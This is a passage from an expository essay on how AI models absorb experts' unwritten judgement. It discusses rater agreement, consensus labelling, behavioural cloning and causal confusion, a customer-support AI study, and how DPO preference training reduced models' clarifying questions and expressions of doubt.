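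κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the doctors agree on 76 cases, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more people. Yang and colleagues' clinicians had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 on the type of message and 0.56 on whether the student needed help.

In the 100 cases that split three to two, pairs of the five doctors agree only 40% of the time on average, less than the 52% expected by chance, so kappa is −0.25. Anyone who saw that figure would want to know what had gone wrong, but people who receive only the merged labels can't see that the doctors disagreed.

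Kappa can mislead when one of the answers is very rare. The clinicians also checked whether the simulated patient kept to its script, and in at least 99.8% of their labels they judged that it had, yet kappa was close to 0. This can happen because if two experts each flag two of 1,000 replies, with no overlap, they still agree on 996, which is almost exactly what chance would produce. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against reading such a value as real disagreement when positive cases are so rare. The moments that should make a surgeon stop are also rare, so a project that discarded every category with a low kappa might discard those first.

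Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. The Tanzanian clinicians who overdiagnosed malaria did so because of beliefs they shared, so a panel of them might have agreed very well.

### Removing errors and removing differences

A team can raise agreement between experts by correcting their mistakes, but also by preventing them from expressing a real difference of opinion. The *CancerGUIDE* project seems to have done some of each. Two doctors independently labelled 11 of the notes and chose the same final treatment in seven (64%). With so few notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The doctors discussed the four notes they disagreed on in an adjudication meeting.

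In one of these cases, a doctor had misjudged the stage of the cancer and corrected it after discussion, which is what adjudication is meant to achieve. Another dispute arose from assumptions about the patient's history. The doctors agreed once they were told to rely strictly on the record, as the written instructions had already implied. This may also have removed a mistake, but doctors routinely fill gaps in records, as Garfinkel's assistants did with the clinic files, and the doctors are often right.

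The last two disputes were about whether the patient's care had complied with the guideline, and Unell and colleagues left both cases out of the benchmark. This raised agreement to seven out of nine, or 78%, without anyone changing an answer. Those two cases may have been the most informative about how oncologists depart from guidelines. Only one doctor labelled each of the other 110 notes, so disagreements could not be detected. At the rate of disagreement before the two cases were removed, about 40 of those notes would have needed a meeting. Unell and colleagues accept that clinicians vary, and suggest that future work should represent clinicians' uncertainty explicitly.

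To catch problems earlier, Chen and colleagues recommend having several experts independently label a small batch that includes many difficult cases. The experts then compare answers and improve the guideline before anyone starts on the full set. If two experts cannot agree, a neutral expert decides, so that the label does not simply go to whoever argues longer. Chen and colleagues also advise matching experts to their exact specialty, since a cardiologist and an oncologist may disagree only because one of them is working outside her field.

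This procedure would probably catch a staging error. The five doctors would also discuss the bus driver's case and perhaps add a line to the guideline: "If three readings are above the threshold, choose 'treat now'." From then on they would all agree, without having learned anything more about the driver.

### One answer or all of them

Consensus labels make sense when a question has a right answer. If five doctors each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Discussion can improve on a majority vote if one doctor has noticed a detail that the others missed. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues coded a sample of papers by hand, their coders agreed 79.2% of the time and disagreed mainly where a paper was unclear. The researchers argue that the labels they settled by discussion are probably closer to the truth than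 any one coder's.

Developers also need something stable to test against. Chen and colleagues use experts' labels to check the language models that grade other models' answers, and they could not do this reliably if the labels contradicted one another. People can also write a consensus down. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method that puts experts' decisions into a codebook of label definitions, which can guide many later cases and be inspected by other people. But a codebook may contain only the experts' decisions and omit the arguments behind them, as Lawndale's heart failure protocol did.

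These arguments apply well to the stage of a tumour but less well to a choice between treating and asking, where careful doctors can differ for good reasons. A minority may also know something the majority does not. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, describe a study in which social work students and members of a local community tried to identify Twitter posts that might lead to violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though community members had trained the students. On a panel of three students and two community members, a majority vote could discard what only the community members knew.

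The alternative is to keep every judgement. Training on all five doctors' answers would push a model towards 60% for treating and 40% for waiting, instead of towards certainty. The developer could then have it ask the patient a question whenever the split was close. But if the finished program simply picks the likelier answer, the minority view is still lost, only later. Having a chatbot question four patients in ten at random wouldn't help either, because each doctor who wanted to wait presumably had a reason that the percentage doesn't record.

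A project can reach a consensus and still keep the range of individual judgements. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the experts answer independently before discussion, so these judgements already exist, and storing them beside the final label would take very little work. Adding a sentence about why a doctor changed her mind would take slightly more, but it would help a later reader tell whether she had corrected a mistake or given way to the others.

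Even the full set of judgements contains only answers that the form allowed. If the developer had offered five drugs and no "wait and ask", the two doubtful doctors would have had to pick a drug, and the data would not have shown their doubts. Experts rarely help make these choices. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 machine-learning papers with terms such as "domain expert" in their titles. Most of the experts supplied data, explained established facts or tried out the finished system, though there were exceptions, including a study that asked clinicians to make decisions about sepsis from experience instead of set guidelines. Díaz and Smith found only four instances of experts helping to decide what a system should predict and how people should use it. A radiologist consulted at that stage would probably have noticed that the earlier mammograms were missing.

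## Learning from demonstrations

Recording a demonstration doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which answers to allow. If a radiologist always gets out the earlier mammograms before giving an opinion, a recording of her at work will show this habit, even if she would never think to mention it. Demonstrations therefore seem a natural way to capture habits that explanations, notes and labels leave out, although even a complete recording of an expert's actions can lack what she was responding to.

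### The average over a missing cue

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. Developers divide the recording into pairs, each consisting of a situation and what the expert did in it, and train the model to predict the action from the situation. If x is the recorded situation and a is the expert's action, training looks for the model π that makes this sum, over all the pairs, as large as possible:

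Σ log π(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability the model gives to action a in situation x, so the model scores best by giving a high probability to whatever the expert did. Training a chatbot on doctors' written answers works the same way. The situation is the patient's question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

Now suppose the expert was also responding to a cue, c, that the recording lacks. Two situations that differ only in c look identical to the model, so it has to give both the same probabilities. With unlimited data, the best it can do is to average the expert's behaviour over the possible values of the cue, weighted by how common each one is:

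π(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) × (probability that the expert does a, given x and c)

Suppose a clinician pauses whenever a patient looks doubtful, which happens in 20% of visits, and never otherwise. The transcripts record her pauses but not the patients' faces, and nothing else in them hints at doubt. A model trained on them learns to pause at random with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, whether or not the patient looks doubtful.

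What happens next depends on how the developer has the model choose its actions. If it samples from the probabilities it learned, it pauses in 20% of visits at random, and the patient is doubtful in only a fifth of those, or 4% of all visits. If it always picks the likeliest action, it never pauses. In 100 visits, the results would look like this on average:

| | Pauses with the 20 doubtful patients | Pauses with the 80 other patients | Visits that match the clinician |
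|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Model that samples | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Model that picks the likeliest action | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Model that always pauses | 20 | 80 | 20 |

A developer who judged these models by how well they matched the record would choose the one that never pauses. But the model that always pauses would serve doubtful patients best, though it would add a few seconds to each of the other visits. A sensible clinician who could not see her patients' faces would probably do much the same, but this clinician could see them, so she never demonstrated that approach.

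More recordings of the same kind would not help, because a million visits would only give a more precise estimate of the 20%. But even a faint trace of the cue would help. Suppose that half of the doubtful patients and 5% of the others say "I suppose so". The phrase occurs in 14 visits out of 100, and the clinician pauses in 10 of those 14. A model that picks the most likely action would pause after the phrase and match her in 86 of the 100 visits. It would still miss the ten doubtful patients who said "fine" like everybody else. The bus driver would be one of them, unless the transcript recorded how long he took to say it.

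### Copying the wrong cue

Recording more information from a demonstration can make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to predict braking from the light. When the model drives, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes, so it never starts. A model trained on the same video with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake when a pedestrian is in front of the car, and it drives well.

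To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues took several standard control tasks and added the expert's previous action to the model's input. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small number on the screen. Models given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to do as well as models without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the model that saw the number predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations better than the model that didn't, but scored fewer points when it played.

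They also cite an earlier driving experiment, in a realistic video-game city, where nobody had planted a distraction. Models given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than models without it. But when they drove, they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

A model trained on hospital records could make the same mistake. When a doctor orders a blood test, the computer might print a label for the tube and log it at the same moment. The model could then learn to order a test when the record contains a label, and score very well on old records. But a new patient would have no label until someone ordered a test, so the model would not order one.

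De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which details the expert used. They train one network that can act on any subset of the details. They then either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the choice of subset most changes the network's action, or let the network try different subsets and see which get good results. On two simpler tasks, testing the subsets this way identified the right details within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks, but not on the Atari games.

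Neither option is easy in medicine, since a model cannot try out twenty ways of prescribing on real patients. De Haan and colleagues had also tested their method only on simplified tasks with planted distractions. Other researchers have looked for remedies that need less experimenting. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with models that just repeat the previous action. Its method needs only the original recordings, because the distraction is known in advance. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs no further help from the expert, but it requires control over how each attempt begins, which is easy with a simulated patient but impossible with a real one.

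All these methods select among details in the recording. They could stop a model from relying on the tube label, but they could not supply a look that no camera recorded.

### When a model could find out for itself

Sometimes the missing information stays the same throughout a task, so a model could work it out along the way. A GP who has known a patient for twenty years may keep her explanations short because she knows that long ones frighten him. A model without that history could begin with a long explanation, get an anxious reply and switch to shorter ones.

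*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains why a cloned model may never switch from a wrong choice. Its simplest example is a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole round. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The learner does not know, but receives feedback after each pull, some of it false. It could find the correct lever by trying all five often enough. But under some settings, the cloned model pulled a lever at random and then kept pulling it. Even after 2,000 pulls, it was right in only a fifth of rounds.

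The model mistakenly treats its own past actions as if the expert had taken them. In the demonstrations, a pull is strong evidence of which lever is correct. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 99% of the time and each of the others 0.25% of the time, and that 20% of the feedback is false. The model pulls the third lever at random and the feedback is "wrong". This should make the third lever four times less likely to be correct, relative to any other lever (0.2 / 0.8). But if the expert had pulled it, the pull would make it 396 times more likely (0.99 / 0.0025). Because the model counts its own random pull as the expert's, it multiplies the two ratios and becomes 99 times more confident in the third lever, despite the negative feedback.

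A language model's own earlier words also affect what it writes next. A model that happened to begin with a long explanation might keep giving long ones, because the doctors it learned from gave long explanations only to patients who wanted them.

The solution is to let the model act during training, so that it learns from situations it got into itself. In a method called DAgger, the expert looks at those situations and says what she would have done. Other methods compare the model's overall behaviour with the expert's. In the lever game, Swamy and colleagues' version of this approach matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. They also tested simulated running tasks in which only the expert knew the target speed from the start. Giving a cloned model its last five time steps made it perform worse, while DAgger could use the same history without a sharp decline.

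The model's experience must eventually reveal the missing information, and its early mistakes must be recoverable. Frightening a patient with a long explanation is usually recoverable, but a cut in the wrong place may not be.

The doubtful look does not meet the first condition. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier proofs that history cannot help when hidden information changes during the task and affects only one step. A look lasts a second or two, and if the patient then says "fine", the rest of the conversation may contain no sign of doubt. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden information that varies within a task, and bounds how far an imitator can fall short of the expert. This bound can help a developer decide whether to trust the model, but it cannot be used to identify the patient who looked doubtful.

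In a conversation, a model can also find out by asking, but an expert's corrections may not teach it to do so. If the clinician reviewed the model's consultations on video, she would say "pause here" for the doubtful patients and "carry on" for the rest. A model that still could not see their faces would average her corrections, just as it averaged her demonstrations. To learn to ask every patient, it would need demonstrations from someone who could not see their faces either, such as a doctor working by telephone.

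### Writing at a desk and recording real work

Demonstrations written at a desk largely meet that requirement. A doctor hired by a developer to answer typed questions works from the same text as the model, so she cannot respond to cues the model will lack, such as a patient's face.

However, she has no patient. She writes one polished answer, nobody replies "fine" after a delay, and she never has to change a plan halfway through. If her instructions ask for a complete answer, a reply that is mostly a question may look unfinished. She also knows somebody will check her answer, so she may describe what a doctor ought to do, as experts tend to when they explain themselves. Her answer to the bus driver's question would probably be accurate and kind, and might well recommend the diuretic.

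Recordings of real work include interruptions, second thoughts, patients' replies and sometimes the result. But the experts in them were also responding to things the microphone did not pick up, and developers need consent to make and use the recordings.

Surgical robots learn from demonstrations that people perform specially for the recording. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot learned to place the clips and make the cuts in a gallbladder removal from about 18,000 short demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. The demonstrations came to 17 hours of video, with captions describing the steps, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. The robot then completed the task without human help on all eight of the new gallbladders it was tested on.

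The operator of such a robot works mainly from its camera view, so the recording contains most of what the operator responds to. But skilled people make few mistakes, and a robot trained only on good grasps has no example to follow after a bad one. The *SRT-H* (2025) team therefore made mistakes on purpose. They missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover, and stored these demonstrations separately from the ordinary ones. One part of the trained system monitors the operation and issues instructions in words, such as "move the right gripper away from me". When it detects a problem, it issues a correction instead of the next task. In one of the team's videos, the robot is about to clip two tubes together, and a correction makes it clip only one.

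Swamy and colleagues' lever game gives some theoretical support for this. Cloned models worked in a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, because the demonstrations then included more of the situations a beginner gets into.

Eight successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%. The organs were outside the body, so the robot didn't have to deal with breathing or real bleeding, though the team did try red dye. The robot could learn to recover only from problems that someone had thought to stage, and a surprise during a real operation might not resemble any of them.

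More recent work is moving closer to real operations. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes demonstrations recorded on a surgeon's own hand-held instruments, without a robot. A robot trained on them removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. *SurgVIL* (2026) calls data collection a central bottleneck and uses existing surgical videos. The public dataset Open-H-Embodiment includes recordings from operations on people. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports that these recordings contain the positions of the surgeon's two hand controllers, the grip, and the use of the clutch, which disconnects the controllers from the instruments.

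Such measurements could preserve a hesitation that no surgeon would write in an operation note. A developer could find every moment when the hands slowed or stopped, but would still have to work out why. Video from inside the body would help if the surgeon had paused because a tumour was stuck to the surrounding tissue, but not if the surgeon had paused because a nurse asked a question.

### The dispute over machine tacit knowledge

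Polanyi's argument that people know more than they can tell was once a good reason to doubt that computers could do skilled work, because programmers had to spell out every step. Expert systems bore out this doubt. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes their limited commercial success and the field's later turn to learning from examples. An expert does not have to know the rule if a model can infer it from examples.

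*Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary from the Washington research organisation Brookings, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can learn it. It draws on a review of 102 randomised trials of employment programmes, such as training and wage subsidies. The programmes' recorded features explained only about 30% of the variation in how well they worked. The commentary suggests that much of the rest may reflect the skill of the people running them.

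That may be true, but an unexplained 70% could also come from measurement error or unrecorded features, as the commentary acknowledges. The commentary also quotes ChatGPT agreeing that it cannot acquire such knowledge, which is poor evidence because the chatbot was probably repeating what people have written about chatbots. The surgical robots are a counterexample to the claim about words. The captions named the steps, but the robot learned how to move from recorded movements.

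Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, has a stronger argument. He set out his doubts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024). In a later paper, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), he and the computer scientist Simon Thorne concentrate on what models have no access to. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them called it "professionally done", but they all decided to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style seemed wrong to them. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, and that language models are not part of these conversations.

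They return to the laser for another example. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and the laser would not work. Laboratories with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept one of the leads short, which turned out to be essential, but a visitor could copy the frame without knowing that the short lead mattered. The reason was widely understood and written down only later.

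The story is evidence both for and against imitation. A model trained on circuit diagrams would have put the capacitor on the bench, but a model trained on video of a working laboratory could have copied the frame, just as the visitors did. Collins and Thorne accept much of this. They can imagine placing a model in a community of physicists to learn from its conversations, though they think it would also need something like a physicist's earlier training. They worry more about models learning from speech in general, without the boundaries that expert groups keep around their discussions.

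The two sides are partly arguing about different obstacles. Polanyi's is that experts cannot state the rule they follow. Learning from examples can overcome this when the recording contains both the cue and the response. In the shock experiment, for instance, a simple program could have learned to predict the subjects' reactions from a list of the syllables and the responses. Collins and Thorne's obstacle is that much of the relevant experience is never recorded, and no method of learning can make up for that.

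### Customer-support agents and their best colleagues

The best evidence that a model can pick up unwritten practice comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. The company gave many of them an AI assistant that read the chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

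The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early language model. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those by top performers. These agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, which took longer at first but avoided solving the wrong problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list knowing when to ask a clarifying question among the skills that are hard to quantify, and say that training on top performers' chats helped the system pick up such habits.

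Most agents got the assistant in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, at different times because there were only two trainers and a limited budget. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's results changed after getting the assistant with how results changed over the same months among agents without it. This controls for lasting differences between agents and for busy periods such as the tax season. Managers chose who went first, so the rollout was not randomised, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

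On average, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from 1.97. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not change significantly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were a little less satisfied.

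This is what one would expect if the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits, since novices have the most to learn from those habits and the best agents already have them. Two other findings support this explanation. After low-skilled agents got the assistant, their writing became more like that of high-skilled agents, with a similarity score rising from 0.55 to 0.61. Agents also handled chats faster during outages of the assistant than they had before getting it, especially if they had used it for several months and followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so that estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that agents had learned something they could use without the assistant.

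Novices may also have gained for more ordinary reasons. The assistant improved agents' English, particularly in the Philippines, and linked to the company's technical documents, where knowledge was already written down. It saved the most time on fairly uncommon problems (14%, compared with about 10% for the most routine ones), where an agent might have had to search for the answer. The study cannot show how much of the 15% gain came from habits like asking questions first. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the earlier evidence as "consistent with" the spread of good practice, which seems about right. The experiment also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

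Text chat is also an unusually favourable setting for imitation. The customer and the agent could not see or hear each other, so nearly everything that a good agent responded to was in the chat log. The agent could detect a customer's hesitation only from the words or the delay before a reply. A similar tool trained on transcripts of the clinician's visits would lack the most important cue, the doubtful look that made her pause.

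The agents also used some of their own judgement, following only 38% of the suggestions on average. A novice who skipped a question because the customer had already answered it was correcting the model's timing. The study therefore shows that people can work better with such a model, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would have handled the customers alone.

### Copying faults

The imitation objective rewards a model equally for predicting an expert's good actions and mistakes. In Braddock and colleagues' tapes, doctors checked patients' understanding so rarely that a model picking the most likely action would never do it.

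A model can still do better than the people it imitates if those people make different mistakes. Suppose ten doctors each forget to ask about allergies in a random 10% of visits. Asking is the most likely action in every visit, so a model that always picks the most likely action will always ask. But the other model lost the clinician's pauses in the same way. A rare lapse and a rare response to a cue that the data doesn't record look the same in the data, so choosing the most likely action removes both.

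Developers can try to choose better examples, as the customer-support company did. If one doctor in ten always asks how patients feel about a new drug and the others never do, a cloned model will ask 10% of the time. If the developer counts each of that doctor's visits nine times, the figure rises to 50%. But somebody has to identify her first. The company could rank its agents by speed, problems solved and customers' ratings. A doctor who asks such questions may be slower than her colleagues, and the benefit may appear only months later, when her patients are still taking the drug.

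A model trained with more weight on the best performers also copies their irrelevant habits, because it can't distinguish them from the habits that made those performers good. The assistant learned to associate "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" with good outcomes. The phrase may have reassured customers, or good agents may just have happened to use it.

Old recordings can also preserve habits that are no longer good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products or conditions change quickly, an assistant could promote outdated practices from its training data. The company they studied had fairly stable products, so the risk was lower there. Medical recommendations change more often, and a model trained on ten years of consultations would learn advice that doctors have since abandoned.

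An AI assistant trained on experts' work can also change how those experts work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best customer-support agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though their own chats became slightly worse. The developer kept training the assistant on those chats. They found no decline in the assistant during the study, but they suggest that companies may eventually need to pay top agents for the examples they provide, because an agent who accepts an adequate suggestion has less reason to think of a better reply.

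## Learning from preferences between answers

The customer-support agents used some of the assistant's suggestions and ignored the rest. Preference data records similar choices, between two answers to the same message. It could capture habits that experts leave out of their explanations and demonstrations. But in the best-studied cases, training on preferences made language models worse at checking in with people, probably in part because raters see so little when they choose.

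### Turning choices into scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers usually train a reward model on raters' choices, using the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point more than the other wins about 73% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula makes the raters' choices as likely as possible.

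Without some restraint, training the language model for high scores could push it towards odd answers unlike any the raters saw, for which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If π₀ is the probability the starting model gave an answer and π is the new probability, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of log(π / π₀)

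Both averages are over the answers the new model writes, and β sets how much the penalty counts. The best possible model has an exact formula:

π = π₀ × exp(r / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀ × exp(r / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

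### From 30% to 0.7%

Suppose patients write in about their blood pressure, and a developer pays doctors to compare two replies to each message. One reply recommends a drug straight away and the other asks a question first. The doctors choose the drug recommendation 60% of the time, matching the three-to-two split among the five doctors who labelled the bus driver's case. Before the model is trained on these choices, it asks a question first in 30% of cases.

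For the Bradley–Terry formula to give 60%, the direct reply must score ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405, more than the question. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a direct reply by exp(0.405 / 0.1), which is about 58. The odds of a question fall from 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7) to 0.0074 (0.43 / 58), so the model now asks in about 0.7% of cases.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the majority and on β:

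| Raters who choose the direct reply | Model asks after training, β = 1 | Model asks after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 96% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 26% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.7% |

With β at 0.1, the penalty does little to keep the model asking questions. Stopping almost entirely raises the model's average reward by 0.12 and incurs a penalty of only 0.03. This is odd, given that the doctors chose the question 40% of the time. A model that matched their choices would ask more often than it did before training.

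The example assumes that there are only two kinds of reply, every question earns the same score, and training reaches the optimum. Real training may stop well before that. A good reward model can also score useful questions higher than pointless ones. Suppose the 60% is an average over two equally common kinds of message. When a message contains everything the doctor needs, 80% of raters choose the direct reply, but when it leaves out something important, only 40% do. If the reward model can tell these messages apart, the trained model almost never asks a question when the message is complete, and asks one about 96% of the time when it isn't. If the reward model can't, the trained model asks 0.7% of the time either way.

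The Bradley–Terry model also treats each choice as evidence of a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it could create a majority, whereas purely random choices would only dilute one.

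### What preference training did to grounding

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for such effects in actual models. They counted three grounding acts, the conversational moves by which people establish that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said. The models they tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But their method measured when a model checked in as well as how often, which matters because a badly timed question can be useless.

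The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write a replacement. The person and the model therefore always responded to the same history. After checking GPT-4's labels against their own, the researchers used it to classify the messages.

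On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, the figures were:

| | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 | Agreement between GPT-3.5 and supporters (κ) | Agreement between two professionals (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.29 |
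| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% | 0 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a separate exercise. Shaikh and colleagues recruited people who gave their occupation as therapist or counsellor, and had two of them independently write the next message for each of 50 histories. Even these professionals agreed only moderately about when to ask, so a model that asks at a different moment from the human supporter is not necessarily wrong. (The 0.48 rests on only four clarifying questions.)

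In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did (in 11.6% of messages, compared with 12.0%), but most of its questions came at different points in the lesson (κ = 0.17). Counting the questions alone would not have shown this difference.

The human supporters were crowd workers who had completed a tutorial on emotional support. The 77.5% shortfall is therefore partly a comparison with trained amateurs, and experienced therapists might check in more or less often.

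To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and repeated the emotional-support test at ten points during each stage. Training on demonstrations did not measurably change κ, but κ fell for all three acts during preference training with DPO. Its correlation with the amount of preference training was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements, where −1 means a perfectly steady decline.

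The number of grounding acts did not fall so consistently. After DPO, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages, down from 20%) but wrote more acknowledgements (19%, up from 12%), and it matched the human supporters less closely in where it used each. In a set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on real people's choices, the rate of grounding acts was 12.1% lower on average after DPO, and κ was 42.5% lower.

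UltraFeedback, the preference data for Mistral, suggests a reason. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If each preferred answer was paired with one rejected answer, the answer without a question won at least 57% of the pairs in which only one answer contained a question. That is close to the 60% in the example above, and with 57% instead, the same calculation gives a model that asks in about 2% of cases.

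However, UltraFeedback is synthetic, and a language model rather than a person judged the answers. Shaikh and colleagues also counted every question in an answer, whatever its purpose, and some answers containing questions may have lost for other reasons. The figures show that answers without questions tended to win in this dataset, but not that human raters dislike being asked questions.

Getting GPT-3.5 to ask more questions was easier than getting it to ask them at the right time. When the researchers instructed it to clarify, follow up and acknowledge "like a trained therapist", and not to overdo it, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Its agreement with the supporters about when to ask them (κ) rose from 0.12 to 0.26, still below the 0.36 between two professionals. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2% of messages,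 but their κ was slightly below zero, so their timing was no better than chance.

### Why a question loses

A rater usually sees a conversation and two possible replies, and judges only those replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this leads raters to prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question, which doesn't help until the user answers it. For example, someone who asks about "football" may mean either of two sports, and a confident answer about one looks complete even if half the people who ask mean the other.

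The rater is also reading help meant for someone else, and knows only what the bus driver typed. If a reply asks, "Would anything in your day make this hard to take?", the driver isn't there to say that his route keeps him from a toilet for three hours, so the question may look to the rater like a delay.

The rater also doesn't find out what happens next. If the driver stops taking the diuretic after a week, nobody goes back to the data and changes the preferred answer.

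People seem to value questions more when the problem is their own. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss a personal health question with two chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version Google had trained and prompted to ask for context. Participants found the version that asked for context more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued such questions even when asking them delayed the answer by several turns.

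The chatbot that asked questions also had a different layout, with its best answer so far in a side panel, so users did not have to wait for something to read. That may explain some of its advantage. These participants did not see the outcome either, since the study told them not to act on the advice. They could judge better than raters whether a question fitted their situation, but not whether it led to better treatment.

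Raters are sometimes right to reject a reply that asks a clarifying question, as when a parent asks for the emergency number. But a rater who sees only one turn often cannot tell whether the user has left something out.

### Raters and expressed doubt

Professionals also hesitate aloud, as when a doctor says "I'm not sure, let me check", and there is more direct evidence that raters mark this down. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four preference datasets, most of them based on human choices. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters preferred plain statements to expressions of either doubt or confidence.

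These differences are small, but a reward model trained on the data greatly enlarged them. In a test with questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and expressions of doubt an average of −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain statement should then be preferred 99.7% of the time, but the raters had chosen texts with expressions of doubt only 9% less often than plain ones.

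Readers cannot easily correct for the missing doubt, because they take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed people the beginnings of answers to hard trivia questions. People relied on the plain beginnings about 90% of the time, as often as on those that expressed certainty. When the beginning expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a public ranking. They had each model choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct one lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five favoured the one without the hedge.

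Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple correction. They measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and removed it before the model calculated its score. The corrected models still favoured plain answers in cases they had judged correctly, but favoured hedged ones in cases they had got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want. The same kind of correction did not work for flattery. It may not work for questions either, because a hedge always has much the same form, while the value of a question depends on what the other person has left unsaid.

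### Judging an answer by what follows

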